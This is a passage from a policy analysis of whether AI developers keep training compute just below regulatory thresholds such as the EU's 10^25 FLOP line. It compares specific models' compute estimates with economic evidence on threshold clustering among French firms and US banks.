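The amount of compute used to train gpt-oss-120b doesn't suggest that OpenAI was avoiding the threshold, although the date might. A developer trying to stay just under it, with the full 30% allowance for error, could have used about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as OpenAI probably did. Money and chips didn't prevent OpenAI from using that much, since the compute would cost only a few million dollars to rent and the company had already trained much larger models. It designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single data-centre chip, and a company that sells closed models has good reason not to give away its best one.

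OpenAI also fine-tuned the model to test whether an attacker could make it dangerous, and reported that it stayed below the company's own "High" risk level. The Code would require similar work above the threshold, so avoiding that requirement would have saved OpenAI little work.

#### Apertus

Apertus is a public project led by the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. According to its technical report, the larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the Commission's shortcut. Even if that estimate were 30% too low, the model would still be under the threshold.

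Reaching 10^25 with the same number of parameters would have taken about 24 trillion tokens and nearly 60% more compute. The project used a public supercomputer that other researchers also need, so the project's compute allocation is the simplest explanation for the size.

The threshold may have mattered as well. The team promotes Apertus as compliant with the EU's rules and published it under a fully open licence. Unlike Meta, it therefore had an exemption to lose by crossing the threshold, and a safety team would have been a greater burden for a university consortium than for Meta. Of these developers, the Apertus team best fits the description of one that would gain by stopping short, but only if it wanted a run slightly above 10^25.

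#### Mistral's large models

Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large 2 is much less certain than its figure for Llama. It relies partly on the model's benchmark scores, and such estimates differ from the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average. The same method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so it would have put that model on the wrong side of the threshold. Mistral Large 2 could in principle also be below the threshold.

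Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, is harder to place. Mistral said that it trained the model on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have the same rated speed as the H100. At half their rated speed, the chips would take about 78 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a two-month run would be below the threshold and a three-month run above it. A cluster this size puts Mistral near the threshold regardless of its view of the law.

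Mistral also has less to gain from staying just under the threshold than its size suggests. The European Commission lists it as a signatory of the Code, and if it follows the safety chapter, it will already have paid for much of what a company must do when it first crosses the threshold. Its next large model would then add mainly the cost of new evaluations.

#### Chinese open models

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

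DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, not money. The ban is a better explanation for how much compute DeepSeek used than the EU threshold, which was three times as high.

However, a shortage of chips didn't keep every Chinese developer below 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Huawei's Pangu Ultra, 1.2 × 10^25 for Zhipu's GLM-4 and 2.5 × 10^25 for ByteDance's Doubao-pro. The developers kept the weights of all three closed. So among Chinese companies too, the largest runs often produced closed models.

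Qwen2.5 72B is the model in the table closest to the threshold, but Alibaba released it eleven months before the duties began. Its 7.9 × 10^24 figure is only the shortcut's estimate from about 73 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the Commission's list of signatories, and if they earn little from European users, they have little reason to shrink a model for the EU.

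Newer mixture-of-experts models could soon reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold. With 37 billion active parameters, a developer would need to train on 45 trillion tokens to reach it, three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. With 60 billion active parameters, 28 trillion would be enough. Reinforcement learning and private synthetic data would add to the compute total, so a developer that doubled both DeepSeek-V3's active parameters and its training tokens would almost certainly cross the threshold.

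### A rule that favoured open weights

A compute threshold can also give developers a reason to publish a model's weights. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting at 10^26 training operations. It did not control published weights, however much compute the model used. That May, days before most companies had to comply, the department announced it was rescinding the framework.

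Under such a rule, a closed developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could avoid the export controls by stopping below 10^26, or by training the larger model and publishing its weights. The rule added no burden for an open developer that crossed 10^26. In the EU, by contrast, open models lose an advantage when they reach the threshold.

A closed developer at that scale would still have given up most of its direct sales by publishing its weights to avoid an export licence, while the licence would have affected only how it stored and used the weights abroad. The framework is therefore unlikely to have led a company like OpenAI to open its best model. It would have mattered more to a company like Meta, which already published its weights and could have kept doing so above 10^26 without asking for permission.

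## Checking the calculation against what firms have done

If the break-even formula is right, a developer that wants several times the EU compute threshold will cross it, and one that wants up to about 1.5 times the threshold will stop just below. Public evidence fits the first prediction but provides little evidence on the second, because the duties are recent and outsiders can't measure most models' training compute precisely enough. Economists have studied the same choice under older laws that put extra duties on firms above a certain number of employees or amount of assets, and those records are good enough to show firms staying below the thresholds.

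### Models above the thresholds

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that level but couldn't rule out. It had reviewed recent releases from companies with enough chips for such runs, the top models on benchmark leaderboards, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It counted each large training run once, so fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B don't add to the total.

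The estimates vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI calls nine of the 33 high-precision, usually because the developer published the model's size and the amount of training data. Another 14 are low-precision, and many of these come from benchmark scores. It calls the other ten speculative, and gives no figure for eight of them.

| Estimated compute ÷ EU threshold | Number of models | Models |
|---|---|---|
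| 1.0 to 1.2 | 6 | Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large, GLM-4, Aramco Metabrain, Pangu Ultra |
| 1.6 to 1.8 | 3 | Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Nemotron-4 340B |
| 2.1 to 3.8 | 10 | Including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 5.0 to 6.4 | 4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Behemoth, GPT-4.5 |
| 15 to 46 | 2 | Claude Opus 4, Grok-3 |
| No figure | 8 | Including o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Veo 3 |

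Six models are within 20% above the threshold, where the formula implies that developers should benefit from stopping short. These models are weak evidence against the formula because the count ends before the duties began in August 2025, so their five developers could cross the threshold without yet having to meet those duties. Inflection-2 came out before the EU had agreed on the Act.

Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. By then OpenAI, Google and Inflection AI had each announced a model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Over the next year and a half, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Nvidia, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco did the same. These nine could all have known where the threshold would be. They didn't know how heavy the duties would be, because the Commission didn't publish its Code of Practice until July 2025. Some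 of them may also never have planned to sell in Europe.

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a model crossing the threshold after the duties took effect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists its release date as 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. Its compute, roughly estimated at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is far outside the range where stopping short makes sense. xAI released Grok 4, at about 50 times the threshold, on 9 July, early enough to get the extra two years the Act gives to models already on the market.

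Very few models exceed 10^26. Epoch AI's list has two, Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, also counted two, but in April 2025, a month before Anthropic released Opus 4. Their second model was probably GPT-4.5, which is at 6.4 × 10^25 on Epoch AI's list but would be at roughly 2 × 10^26 if OpenAI used ten times GPT-4's compute. Adding Grok 4 brings the total to three or four by July 2025.

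These seem to be the latest first-hand counts, and everything newer is a forecast. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above it by the end of 2028.

#### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. No known model exceeded that threshold in those 15 months. xAI released Grok-3, the first known model above the threshold, four weeks after the revocation.

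The dates don't support reading this as avoidance. At half their rated speed, 100,000 H100 chips would need about 108 days to perform Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and 200,000 chips would need 54. xAI must therefore have done much of the training while the order was in force. The largest earlier runs with compute estimates used 5 to 6 × 10^25 operations, about half the reporting threshold. A developer trying to use as much compute as it could without reporting would have gone closer to the threshold.

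### What developers have said about the size of their runs

Epoch AI's notes on individual models record what developers have said about training them when it helps estimate compute. For example, Inflection AI published the training compute of Inflection-2, and Dario Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". The notes contain no statement from a developer that it sized a run to stay under a legal threshold.

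That is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. Epoch AI collected data on compute, not motives, and a company that had cut a model's training compute to avoid safety duties would gain nothing by announcing it. The public explanations for particular models' compute, such as DeepSeek's shortage of chips, are also more flattering than a wish to avoid regulation.

### Why the counts can't reveal clustering

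Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train could easily be estimated at 4 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. Only a few dozen models are near the 10^25 threshold, and Kumar and Manning found no standard distribution that clearly fits training compute, so nobody can say how many models would fall just under the threshold without the law.

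Inflection-2.5's developer said the model took 40% of the compute of GPT-4. With Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI nevertheless lists the model at 10^25, on the assumption that a model better than Inflection-2 took at least as much compute. The assumption is reasonable, but it would hide a developer that stops short of the threshold and makes up the difference with better methods. Estimates from benchmark scores have the same bias.

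Meta reported that it trained its video model Movie Gen with slightly under 10^25 FLOP. But it announced Movie Gen in October 2024, three months after releasing Llama 3.1 405B at nearly four times the threshold, so it probably didn't choose Movie Gen's size to avoid the EU's duties.

### French firms at 50 employees

In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. It must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. It also has to send the labour ministry detailed monthly reports on its contracts, and mass dismissals become more expensive.

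Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the effect with tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Their main estimates are for manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000. Firm sizes normally follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. France has more firms just below 50 employees than this pattern predicts, with a peak at 49. The number then drops sharply, and there are fewer firms than predicted up to about 59 employees. Above that, the smooth decline resumes at a lower level.

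The economists assumed that each firm picks its most profitable size, and calculated that the duties would have to cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour to produce this pattern. A small fixed gain offsets part of this cost, perhaps because firms run better once they have to collect the required information. For a firm with 59 employees, the net cost is about €13,900 a year, or less than 1% of its wage bill.

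The equations in Garicano and colleagues' paper also imply a break-even ratio, although they don't use that term. A firm that is indifferent between staying at 49 employees and crossing the threshold would have had about 66 without the duties, a ratio of about 1.35. That is close to the 1.46 for the EU compute threshold, even though crossing 10^25 for the first time costs about 9% of the compute bill and the French duties cost much less. French firms respond to the smaller cost because they give up much less by staying small. Garicano and colleagues assume that output rises with the 0.8 power of labour, while the formula for AI developers assumes that earnings rise only with the logarithm of compute, so the French profit curve is about five times flatter near the preferred size, relative to the budget.

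The French firms just below 50 employees could have been lying about their headcount or splitting themselves up, which would make them a poor guide to developers that obey the law and train less. Garicano and colleagues doubt that lying explains much, since France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Splitting can't be the whole explanation, because firms that don't belong to a larger group also cluster below 50. Firms just below the threshold are also more productive than their size would suggest, as we'd expect if they would otherwise have grown.

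Some firms found substitutes for the workers they didn't hire. Just under the threshold, annual hours per employee rise from about 1,650 to 1,710, and investment per worker jumps. This resembles a developer spending more on uncounted compute. The effect in France was modest.

Most firms with 49 employees, just under the threshold, had grown or shrunk by the next year. About 12% had exactly 49 again, three times the equivalent share for firms with 47.

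Other plausible assumptions about returns to scale would change the 2.3% to anything from 0.7% to 5.9%. Researchers have looked for similar bulges in countries such as Italy and India and found little effect on the distribution of firm sizes. Garicano and colleagues suggest that enforcement there may be uneven, several thresholds may overlap, or the employment data may be too poor to show an effect.

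The last possibility matters most for AI. In the French data, the typical error in a firm's measured size is about 0.12 on a logarithmic scale. Garicano and colleagues show that an error of 0.5 would make the bulge almost impossible to see, though it would still be there. On the same scale, Epoch AI's average error for benchmark-based estimates is 0.79.

### American banks at $10 billion

The 2010 Dodd–Frank Act puts extra requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes three of them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau starts to examine the bank, using a 924-page manual. The bank must run a stress test every year. The law also caps the fee the bank can charge merchants on debit card payments at about half the previous average. Fed economists estimated that the cap alone costs banks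 above the threshold about $10 billion a year in total.

This burden is heavier than paperwork because crossing the threshold cuts a bank's income. The closest equivalent in AI would be a ban or delay that keeps a model off the market.

*Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) compared banks near $10 billion with a control group, before and after the new rules. It found that banks grew more slowly as they approached the threshold, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. While they were holding back, they earned a lower return on their assets.

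Of the 93 banks that reached $8 billion at some point before 2015, only three were still under $10 billion at the end of 2016. Ballew and colleagues think the banks were putting off the crossing until they could make it worthwhile.

Nicoletti explained the acquisitions in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. The new requirements bring fixed costs, which a bank much larger than $10 billion can spread over more income-earning assets. A bank with $10.1 billion bears those costs with few extra assets to spread them over. *Bright Lines* (Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew, 2018), an earlier summary of the research, reported that banks near the line were more likely to buy another bank than similar banks had been before the Act. They also paid more and chose bigger targets. The later paper adds that the targets were riskier.

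The evidence is limited because the study compares banks of different sizes rather than following the same banks over time. Controlling for fixed differences between individual banks left the estimates about the same size but no longer statistically significant. There were also too few banks near the threshold for the usual test of a sudden break. Frontier AI has even fewer firms, so it is certainly too small a field for that test.

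In *Watch What They Do*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao found more banks than expected just under $10 billion in assets and just under $50 billion, another threshold in the same Act. They write that many banks shrink their assets to avoid the rules. The excess could last even if hardly any bank stays under a threshold permanently, because new banks can replace those that leave.

The best evidence that the duties cause the clustering is that it moved when the rules changed. In 2019, regulators replaced the single $50 billion threshold for large banks with four categories, each adding a smaller set of requirements. Siedlarek and Wang (2026) found that between 2016 and 2023 the cluster below $50 billion shrank, while new ones appeared below $100 billion and $250 billion. The banks had the same kind of owners and managers before and after the change. Clustering persisted even though regulators had divided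 the duties into smaller steps, which is a reason not to expect too much from a similar reform of compute thresholds.

### Small companies and the audit exemption

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies in America to have an outside audit of their financial controls. Securities rules exempt companies whose "public float", the value of the shares held by outside investors, is below $75 million. Much of the audit's cost is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's profits.

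Ballew and colleagues cite Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), who found that companies acted to keep their float below the threshold. The audit is the closest of these duties to what the AI laws require, because it involves checks and documents rather than a cap on income.

The parallel is also weaker because managers can reduce a company's float without turning away customers. Float depends on the share price and on who holds the shares, so they can lower it by paying out cash or buying back shares. A developer that lowers its training compute has to train a weaker model, unless it moves work outside the count.

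### How far the comparison with AI holds

A compute threshold imposes a cost all at once, at a point the firm can foresee, which is the main feature that produces clustering in these other fields. Even a small cost can be enough, since French firms gave up part of their growth to avoid duties worth under 1% of the wage bill. A developer that would otherwise land at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP faces a larger cost relative to its budget, and it would be surprising if no such developer ever reduced a training run to stay under the threshold.

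The French and American evidence also supports the upper limit. The firms that held back would otherwise have been somewhat over the threshold. Firms that wanted to be several times larger grew past it, and banks that decided to cross it tried to get well beyond it.

But a developer doesn't need an acquisition to do what the banks did. It can keep this year's model just under 10^25, use the time to hire a safety team, and make the next run several times larger. If its runs grow fivefold a year, as frontier runs have, they grow from the threshold to 1.46 times that size in under three months. A bank growing by 10% a year would take about four years to grow by the same proportion.

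There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than the roughly 200,000 manufacturers the French economists studied. In Epoch AI's historical data, a median of three notable models released each year used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. If one or two developers a year stopped just short of a threshold, it could matter a good deal to the regulator, but no statistical test would detect them. The evidence would have to come from the companies' planning documents or staff.

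A manufacturer that stays at 49 employees also loses only the profit from some extra sales, not customers who leave because a rival has 60, whereas an AI developer competing for first place can lose customers over a small gap in capability. The French and banking results therefore probably overstate how readily OpenAI or Google would hold back. They are a better guide to how a second-rank developer would behave.

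Under the American state laws, however, a company that has once crossed 10^26 FLOP remains a frontier developer, whereas a French firm that crosses 50 employees can shrink again and a bank can sell assets. A large company whose preferred run is just over the threshold therefore has more reason to put off its first crossing than a French employer with the same costs.
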